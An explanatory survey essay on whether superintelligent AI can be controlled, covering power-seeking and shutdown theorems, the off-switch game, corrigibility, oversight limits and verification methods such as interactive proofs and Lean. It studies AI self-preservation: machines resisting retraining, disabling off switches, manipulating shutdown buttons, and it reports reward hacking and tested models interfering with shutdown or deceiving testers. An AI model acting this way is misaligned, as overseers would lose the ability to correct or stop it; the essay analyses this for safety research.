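In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove mathematically that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They consider it useful to think of human cognition as a form of computation, and their proof does not assume that minds are more than computers.

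They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She wants a program, A, that responds suitably to a situation, s, somewhat more often than random guessing would:

probability that A(s) is suitable ≥ (suitable behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε

If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, guessing works 1% of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin, ε, that may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. The engineer needs only a reasonable chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low so that the real task would be at least as hard as this one.

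Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains that the proof relies on a puzzle that computer scientists have already shown to be intractable. Given a stream of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, the puzzle is to tell whether a short, efficient program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. If the engineer had an efficient method of learning, she could solve the puzzle by applying the method to the examples and checking whether it found a program that beat chance, so no such method can exist.

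But the examples in the puzzle can come from almost any source, including codes designed to hide every pattern, whereas the engineer's examples come from human behaviour, which is full of patterns. Chess players, for example, choose only moves that the rules permit. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle. Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would "prove" that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is easy.

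A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including one that scrambles its results beyond recognition. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads, because human working memory is limited. If they use pen and paper, their notes could become part of the training data and make the procedure easier to learn. A network's design can also suit it to one kind of data. Image-recognition networks, for example, learn from photographs much more easily than an arbitrary method would.

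The theorem does not show that human behaviour is unlearnable, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved it learnable. Even a sound version of the theorem would rule out only one way of building a human-like system. It would not prevent a machine from surpassing people by different methods, as chess programs do.

### A doubt about language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts large language models in particular, though people sometimes count him among these sceptics. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports his view that such models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long favoured systems that learn how the physical world works, for instance from video, and use that knowledge to plan. Those systems would also run on computers, so his view is no reason to think that computation cannot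 produce superintelligence. If he is right, companies may be spending their money on the wrong design, and superintelligence may take longer to arrive.

### What the sceptical view implies for control

A machine that understands nothing can still outperform the people who supervise it. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. He answered that the robot would have no mental states and would simply move as a result of its wiring and program. Even without mental states, though, the robot would still drive in the nails. Similarly, a program with no inner life could find flaws in a bank's software or persuade voters better than any person could, and its lack of understanding would not make it easier to stop.

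A machine also would not need feelings to work against people. Deep Blue protected its king without any desire to win. It calculated which moves led to better positions, and Kasparov had to respond to them whether or not the machine felt anything.

Beliefs about consciousness could still affect control. Supervisors who think a machine can suffer may hesitate to switch it off, whether or not it can. If Seth is right about human biases, they could easily believe this of a machine that feels nothing.

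Only a limit on performance in the abilities that give a machine power would remove the danger. Landgrebe and Smith, whose book is subtitled *AI without Fear*, argue that machines will never have general intelligence. But a machine that never learned to comfort a child might still surpass every human expert at cyberattacks or weapons design. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Step 4 is the claim that people could not reliably keep up this kind of review with a machine far more capable than themselves.

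## Why might a machine resist being corrected or switched off?

A machine pursuing a goal has a reason to stay on, because it usually cannot achieve the goal once it is off. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing the goal. Neither reason depends on feelings, since a "goal" in this debate means whatever outcome a system's choices work towards. Researchers disagree about how strong these reasons would be in a real system, and about whether engineers could remove them without making the system much less useful.

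### Intelligence does not fix goals

Bostrom (2012) claims in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the "orthogonality thesis". A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease.

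Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths and act on them. He replies that even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to fully grasp them.

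The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Engineers do not pick a machine's goals at random, and a system they train to cure diseases is more likely to work on diseases than on sand. But training can produce goals that the engineers did not intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the brick on end instead. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

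Thorstad, who is sceptical of the case for catastrophe, expects such errors to become rarer and milder as systems learn from broader data. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer shows that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do, because a system can understand human values and still pursue something else.

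### Different goals, similar means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives". Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined these as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. They include protecting oneself, acquiring resources and guarding one's goals against change. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, his argument that nearly all final goals share certain instrumental goals. He discusses five, along with circumstances in which each would matter less:

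| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The machine can keep working towards its goal | A copy could carry on the work |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will go on pursuing them | Others will cooperate only if it changes them |
| Reasoning better | It makes fewer mistakes | It can get reliable advice from others |
| Better technology | It achieves more with the same materials | Development costs more than it returns |
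| More resources | Almost any project can use energy and matter | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to obtain |

A machine might resist correction even if nobody planned to turn it off (second row). Suppose that a machine's goal is to calculate digits of pi and its engineers want to retrain it to design medicines. The retrained machine would calculate fewer digits, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the retraining. Bostrom considers this reason more fundamental than survival for software, which can easily move to another computer or copy itself.

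A machine with a modest goal could still use a lot of resources pursuing it. If it had to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could keep using resources to check and recheck its count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would have no reason to stop unless something else was worth more to it.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a finite set of states, each of which gives a fixed reward. An agent's actions move it from state to state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that yield the greatest total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

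They define the power of a state s as the average reward that an optimal agent could obtain after leaving it, taken across many possible sets of rewards:

power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the greatest total reward obtainable from s onwards. R(s), the reward for already being in s, is left out because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

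Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever and gets ½ per step on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. These averages measure power, so an agent has less power when it is off than when it can choose between two states.

The theorem compares actions by shuffling the rewards among the states. For example, an agent might end up in one of three states: off, in room A or in room B. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to arrange them. Off has the highest reward in two arrangements, and an agent that cares enough about the future stays on in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the futures available after one action include a copy of every future available after another, at least as many arrangements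 favour the first action as the second. Shutdown usually offers a single unchanging future, so fewer arrangements tend to favour it. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one small environment, they raised the guaranteed minimum share of arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters.

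The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and that its environment has the right symmetry. Trained systems are not optimal, and Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to them for later work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses this in a separate chapter.

A deeper problem is that training does not assign rewards at random. Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. In three-quarters of the possible arrangements of his values, he would prefer one of the crimes. But his preference for helping is not luck, because his upbringing did not arrange his values at random. A machine's training may likewise make some arrangements far more probable than others.

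He also imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which a machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there. Engineers could then make machines harmless simply by offering them Dreamland. A sensible machine would more likely treat Dreamland as another way of being off, and in that case we can infer little from the number of states about what it will do.

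Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring the result closer to trained systems. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it met during training, and show that it may be very likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training also affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that equal probabilities are implausible, but the system that collected keys shows that what a system learns in training can carry over badly to new situations.

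The theorem is still useful because it shows that the structure of a task can make an agent tend to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct. It does not establish how likely this tendency is in any system a company might train, or that the agent would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to take resources at others' expense.

### The off-switch game

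Under some conditions, a machine would choose to keep its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person. The robot can bypass the switch by acting at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it. The robot aims only to benefit the person, but it is unsure how good the action would be for her.

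Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is and decides correctly. The robot's options are worth:

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch itself off: 0

Defer to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A robot that is trying to help a person has reason to let her switch it off, because if she is perfectly rational, she will stop its action only if the action is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting without her approval or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

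Now suppose that the robot is certain the action is worth +10, and that the person wrongly stops it one time in ten:

Act at once: 10

Defer to her: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot prefers to act, so it bypasses the switch for the human's own good. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger is that a machine could be just as certain when it is wrong.

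Most real cases lie between these two. If the person errs one time in ten in either direction and the robot has its original doubts, deferring is worth:

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

The robot still defers, but the advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. With these payoffs, it stops deferring once its confidence passes 18/19, or about 95%. A machine that keeps learning what people want may therefore defer for a while and then stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch and learn what it needs before deciding whether to act.

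Making the robot as unsure as possible would not solve this, because it would then be too inefficient to be useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch if the person's rationality is limited.

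The game's most demanding assumption is that the robot already aims to benefit the person. A robot with a goal of its own would learn nothing useful from her decision to stop it, and waiting for that decision would only make it more likely to fail. The game shows how a well-meaning machine could remain under control, but engineers would first have to build a machine with that aim.

### Why corrigibility is hard to build

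Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. In 2015, Soares and three colleagues proposed that a corrigible system must tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

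One idea is to reward the machine for shutting down. But if the reward is too small, the machine has a reason to prevent people from using its off switch, and if it is too large, the machine has a reason to get them to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best Soares's team could achieve was a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a machine would have no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to repair it.

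In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the problem is more general. Suppose that people will press a shutdown button with probability 0.5, and that the machine can lower this to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. It values the future at 10 if it stays on and at 4 if it is off:

Prevent pressing: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

Cause pressing: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

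The machine interferes to stay on. If being off were worth 12, the three options would be worth 10.2, 11 and 11.8, and the machine would try to get itself switched off. Thornley's first theorem is that a machine that prefers one future to the other will manipulate the button to get the one it prefers.

Thorstad says the theorem rests on six assumptions. Five concern consistent choice and planning, for example that a machine that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the machine cares only about the consequences of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. Thornley proved two more theorems, and according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the three together show that such machines will often manipulate the button even when they must give something up to do so. Qualities that make a machine useful can strengthen this incentive. A patient machine, for example,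 will give up more now to secure a long future.

The theorems apply only to machines that meet the assumptions, so a designer could try to build one that doesn't meet the sixth, which is an obvious candidate. Engineers could try to make a machine averse to touching the button, but Thornley argues that this aversion would be difficult to train. The penalty for touching the button would also have to exceed anything the machine could gain. *The Law of Stop* cites a 2025 paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, who conclude that the penalty should be infinitely larger than the value of the machine's task.

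Thornley proposes building machines that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such a machine would rather collect five coins than three in a ten-minute run, but it has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one, however many coins each offers. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to run longer. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. The agents chose almost evenly between short and long runs and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

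Thorstad objects that such an agent would still choose the short run about half the time, even if a longer one would yield a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness only against the best result for the same length of run, and they acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The method may suit machines whose work divides into short tasks better than machines that run long projects.

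A machine that learns from experience may find that interruptions reduce its reward and learn to disable the button used to interrupt it. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong identified learning methods with which a machine eventually behaves as if nobody had interrupted it, within certain limits on how often people interrupt. These methods stop interruptions from teaching the machine to resist, but a machine that can work out for itself what the button does would still have an incentive to disable it.

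Thorstad thinks that the theorems leave out the most important event, the request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, and that a machine that cares at all about people should take it into account. He accepts that a machine may not always do what people want, but thinks that this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

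This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as predictions of disaster. But the request works for the same reason deferring works in the off-switch game, and it fails in the same two cases, when the machine doesn't care about people and when it is too sure they are mistaken. A superintelligence would often have good grounds for thinking people were mistaken.

### Do machines lack a drive to dominate?

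LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that such fears project human nature onto machines. People and other social animals compete for status and territory because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Machines did not evolve this way, so on this view intelligence alone would not make them want power, and they would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone built in a desire to do so.

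Bostrom agrees with much of this. He warns against expecting human drives and passions in machines, and the claim that intelligence does not bring a desire for power fits his orthogonality thesis. But his argument does not depend on a drive. He notes that most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, yet they do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. A machine could protect its power supply for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise attribute the incentive for self-preservation to the pursuit of an objective rather than to a built-in instinct.

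The objection rules out some popular fears, such as a machine that resents its makers or enjoys ruling them. It also suggests that designers have more freedom than evolution had, because they can try to build systems with limited goals and no interest in the distant future. But a machine with no drive to dominate could still resist being switched off, since even an ordinary task can give it an incentive to stay on.

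### How strong is the tendency?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants Bostrom several assumptions and still finds the tendency weak. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is more likely to make than if she chose at random. He finds that she tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her desires and to choose actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

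Part of Gallow's explanation is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the milk. Some argue that a superintelligence could gain resources with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this argument relies on knowing what Sia wants.

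Defenders of Bostrom can point to what Gallow concedes. A bias towards preserving its desires gives a machine a reason to resist correction, which is half of the control problem. A bias towards having more choices later will often favour staying on, because a machine that is off has no choices, though Gallow stresses that keeping choices open is not the same as staying on. Real machines' desires also aren't random, because companies want systems that finish long and difficult tasks. A machine that reliably pursues such a task has more reason to avoid interruption than one with an arbitrary wish. Some language models have already interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests.

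Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal of its own. This may be right about rationality, but a machine that compares possible futures by its present goals will still give a low score to futures in which it pursues something else, even if changing its goals would not be irrational.

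The strength of the tendency also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can pursue power without destroying all its rivals. Thorstad makes a similar point: many people want money, but few rob banks. However, locks, guards and police also deter people from robbing banks, and a machine that could defeat its overseers would have much less to lose by acting on a weak preference.

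## Can people oversee a system that thinks faster and better than they do?

A machine with a reason to resist correction is less dangerous if people can see what it is doing and stop it in time. With a superintelligence, people might have too little time to respond, be unable to predict its plans, or fail to recognise a bad plan when they read one. This makes oversight difficult but not hopeless, because people can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. Such checks work best when the question can be stated exactly, but many of the most important questions about a superintelligence cannot be stated that way.

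### Speed, prediction and evaluation

At 10,000 times human pace, the factor that Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate what physics allows, one minute of human deliberation gives the machine about a week:

10,000 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes per day ≈ 6.9 days

Suppose the machine runs 10,000 times faster than a person and needs approval once an hour by its own clock. It would make 10,000 requests in each human hour, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each could handle 12. A company could hire more than 800 reviewers, but each request would still take five minutes, or about five weeks by the machine's clock. No existing system is this fast. In Cerebras's demonstration, a model wrote at 420 times the pace of speech, which makes one human minute equivalent to seven hours for the model.

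A machine's greater speed mainly prevents people from intervening while it is acting. They can still set limits beforehand or review the results afterwards, though a review comes too late if the damage is permanent. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate measures that operate before or during an action from oversight that comes afterwards, and complain that policy papers often confuse the two.

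The idea that people can't predict a smarter mind's actions goes back to Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had run into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine them. Yudkowsky later illustrated the point with chess. An amateur who plays a grandmaster can foresee that she will lose, but not which moves will beat her. If she could foresee every move, she could play as well as the grandmaster. Overseers of a much better planner therefore can't list all its dangerous moves in advance and forbid them.

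An amateur chess player can predict that she will lose to a much stronger opponent only because she knows the opponent wants to win, and overseers may not know what a machine wants. But if an opponent's resources are limited, we can make firm predictions without knowing its goals or its skill. Even a perfect player cannot checkmate anyone with only a king. A machine with few resources might be just as predictable if its overseers knew every action it could take, but nobody has a complete list of possible actions outside chess.

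People may be able to read a superintelligent machine's whole plan and still be unable to judge it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. If experts can misjudge a move in this way, they can also make the opposite error and approve a harmful plan because it looks brilliant. This problem remains even if the machine's goals are good. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* includes errors of calculation among the ways a superintelligence could cause a disaster, and people would have to notice such an error without being able to do the calculation themselves.

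### Must a controller be as complex as what it controls?

Some writers think a law from 1956 shows that people cannot control a more capable system. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. His law of requisite variety is about a regulator that tries to keep an outcome steady in the face of disturbances. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in. If each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance, then:

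number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a machine can do 1,000 things and its overseer has 10 possible responses. However cleverly the overseer chooses, at least 100 outcomes remain possible. The overseer would need 1,000 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

The mathematics is correct, but many practical controls do not meet its condition. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, but it keeps a room comfortable in many kinds of weather because different kinds often need the same response. A working off switch is a clearer exception because it turns all 1,000 of the machine's possible actions into the same outcome.

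Ashby's law does show that crude controls cannot steer precisely. Someone with only an off switch can choose whether the machine runs, but not what it does while running. The switch is also useful only to people who can tell when to press it, so the evaluation gap limits it too. Ashby thought a small regulator could overcome the limits of its own capacity by building or selecting a larger one, much as a business owner hires managers.

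### Gorillas, toddlers and babies

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people facing much more intelligent machines to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human lineage and whose survival now depends on human decisions. His "gorilla problem", as Transpolitica quotes it, is the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among such machines.

The comparison between gorillas and people shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one without any hatred on either side. But gorillas did not design people, and they could not test early humans, retrain them or decide how many to make. Engineers can do all of this with a machine, at least at first. People gained their power over gorillas through individual intelligence and by working in large groups and building on the knowledge of earlier generations, so the analogy fits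 a society of machines better than a single one.

Hinton told a conference in Geneva in April 2026 that there are "very few models" of something leaving much less intelligent beings free (Malay Mail, *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’*, 2026). He had earlier compared people facing a superintelligence to a three-year-old whom an adult can bribe with a sweet. The one exception he offered was a mother whose baby controls her, and he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. Playtech's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că relația omenirii cu AI-ul superinteligent va semăna* reports both comparisons.

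Hinton's pattern has other exceptions. Presidents direct physicists, and *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite with no brain, can make an infected rat lose its fear of cats. But the gap in intelligence between a president and a physicist is small compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence, and the parasite evolved this ability over millions of years. The pattern is real, though a pattern among animals is weak evidence about machines that people design.

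His own exception is also not a case of control, because a baby can get its mother's attention by crying but cannot correct her values or replace her, and its safety depends on her continuing to care. A machine with maternal instincts would likewise be aligned with people but not under their control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the proposal, saying that people should never give up their dignity.

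On 13 November 2026, Hinton warned EU leaders at an informal summit in Dublin that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said afterwards that he had described "enormous risks" from "runaway AI" and urged Europe to start a system of global governance. McCurry's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* quotes her as saying that the discussion then turned to how governments could control new AI systems, with drug testing as a possible model. Hinton had been blunter in Toronto before the summit, where he said that people would not control a superintelligence because it would control them (Digi24, *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, citing The Telegraph). His warning in Dublin was conditional, and calling for regulation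 makes sense only if regulation might work.

Drug testing is a useful comparison because regulators routinely approve medicines they could not have invented. They can judge a drug by what happens to patients, even if nobody fully understands how it works. But a molecule does not behave differently in a trial, whereas some AI systems have already deceived the people who tested them.

### The slow chief executive

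Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) makes a fuller case. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not keep this level of control over a superintelligence, for three reasons:

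1. Control puts people in conflict with a faster and more capable strategist, and they would lose whatever restrictions they began with.
2. Even if the machine's aims matched theirs perfectly, the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless.
3. Companies are racing one another and have economic reasons to hand decisions to machines, and the machines might spread on their own.

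He illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of her company's pace. In what feels to her like one working week, the company does nearly a year's work. She can read only a tiny fraction of its reports, and many of her instructions are out of date by the time anyone receives them. The company also grows quickly, and its aims may drift away from hers.

People can pause a computer, unlike the executive, who cannot pause her company. They could stop the machine every evening and spend a month reading what it had done. Aguirre's third argument is a reason to expect they won't, because a rival whose machine kept running would gain an advantage. Like Vinge's argument about unrestricted rivals, this shows only that control is hard.

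His second argument is more troubling, because it applies even to a cooperative machine. If people can follow its work only through its own summaries, those summaries largely determine what they know. But his definition of control requires more than the ability to direct, correct and stop a system. An airline can tell a pilot where to fly without following everything the pilot does. Aguirre concedes that people might in theory build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, which have mathematical proofs about their behaviour, if they increased its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities.

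### Checking can be easier than finding

In August 2026, Hinton told CNN that he did not believe people could keep control of superintelligent machines by "just outthinking them so they can't escape" (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*). Some methods of checking do not require people to outthink the machine.

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For well-chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method could find the factors on today's computers within a human lifetime, but a laptop can check proposed factors almost instantly. The check is equally reliable whoever supplied the answer, even if it was a superintelligence trying to deceive.

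For many useful problems, it is easy to measure how good a proposed answer is but hard to confirm that it is the best one. A delivery company, for example, can easily add up the length of a proposed route. But to know whether a shorter one exists, it might have to examine an enormous number of alternatives or trust the machine.

### Questioning a machine that may be lying

In the 1980s, computer scientists found a way to check some claims of this kind by questioning. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier that a true claim is true, but a false claim will almost certainly be rejected no matter how the prover answers.

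A colour-blind man can test a woman's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she sees a difference, she always answers correctly. If there is no difference, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give him good evidence of a difference that he cannot see.

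The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues devised in 1990, applies the same principle to long calculations. Suppose a machine claims to have added up the values of a formula for every combination of some yes-or-no choices, with each choice written as 0 or 1. For the formula 2xy + x + 3y, the four combinations give 0, 3, 1 and 6, so the total is 10. An overseer can check it in three steps:

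1. The machine adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and reports 4x + 3. The overseer tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 7 = 10, which matches the claim.
2. The overseer picks a random value for x, say 5, for which 4x + 3 is 23. The machine reports the original formula with x = 5, which is 13y + 5. Trying y = 0 and y = 1 gives 5 + 18 = 23, which also matches.
3. The overseer picks a random value for y, say 2, for which 13y + 5 is 31. Putting x = 5 and y = 2 into the original formula also gives 31, so the overseer accepts the total.

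If the machine had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to report a line other than 4x + 3 in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random value of x the false line would almost certainly disagree with the true one. The machine would then have to justify another false number in step 2, and the overseer would very probably detect the error by doing the calculation in step 3.

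An overseer could check two choices without a protocol, but 50 choices have about 10¹⁵ combinations. With the protocol, the overseer can check the formula's total over all of them in 50 rounds, evaluating the formula only once, at the end. The full method keeps the numbers manageable by using only remainders after division by a large prime. With a prime of about a trillion and a formula of this kind, a false total would go undetected with a probability of at most one in 20 billion.

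Later in 1990, Adi Shamir proved that the method lets an efficient verifier check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. These problems include working out who wins many board games with perfect play, so people can in principle close the evaluation gap for games far beyond their own skill. But the machine may need an astronomical amount of computing to answer the overseer's questions, and the overseer must choose numbers that the machine cannot predict. The original problem must also have an exact mathematical form.

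### Proofs that a small program can check

Formal proof checking is already in everyday use. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules. People need to trust the kernel, but not the author or the much larger program that found the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. Few people could judge so much advanced mathematics by reading it, but a computer can check the Lean proofs quickly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The same model may have written both kinds, but people can trust the results with Lean proofs more because a computer can check them.

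The proof assistant Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think. Its main mathematical library treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a carelessly written theorem may be true only because of that convention. A theorem also proves nothing useful if its assumptions can never all be true at once. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, although these are usually far shorter than the proof.

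Engineers can use similar methods to prove that software does what its specification requires. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. It took about 200,000 lines of proof to verify about 8,700 lines of C code. A machine that writes such proofs cheaply could make it practical to verify much more software. People could then use a superhuman system to strengthen their oversight without having to trust it.

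### Claims that nobody can state formally

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) doubts that people can ever fully control advanced AI, but he gives a simple noughts-and-crosses program as an example of a system they can control. Programmers can inspect every line of the program and verify that it is safe. It is easy to state what the program should do because the rules of the game are short.

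Nobody has a comparable specification for a machine that advises a government. Suppose it recommends a tax reform and claims that the reform will leave people better off. Proving this would require a definition of "better off", which people disagree about, and a model of how millions of taxpayers will respond. Even if a proof showed that the conclusion follows from the model, people would still need observations to check whether the model fits the country. The same difficulty applies to the claims that matter most for control, such as the claim that a message is not manipulative or that a machine will still accept correction next year.

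Outside mathematics, checking an answer can be harder than finding one. A reviewer has to find every serious flaw in a long plan, while a dishonest expert needs to hide only one. Hinton made a similar point about cyberattacks at the conference where he spoke to CNN, saying that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Slower machines, AI assistants and institutions

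Operators can close the speed gap by pausing a machine's computation while they review its plans. If they delay only its actions, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than people gets the equivalent of about 27 years to think during one day of review. Both methods slow decisions down. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by NDTV, see a critical threshold where keeping meaningful human authority means accepting slower decisions or worse results. A laboratory can wait a month for approval of a new drug, but an army under attack may not be able to wait a minute. Extra time also doesn't make every plan understandable, just as more time on the clock wouldn't let a beginner understand a grandmaster's moves.

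AI assistants could help reviewers who are out of their depth. An assistant might search a 10,000-page plan for contradictions and direct people to the passages that deserve attention. The reviewers would not have to take its word for a flaw that they could check themselves. They would have to trust it when it found nothing, though, and an assistant with similar training might miss the same flaw. If each assistant in a chain vouches for a slightly more capable one, the errors also add up. With five links that are each 95% reliable and fail independently, all five hold only about 77% of the time:

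0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

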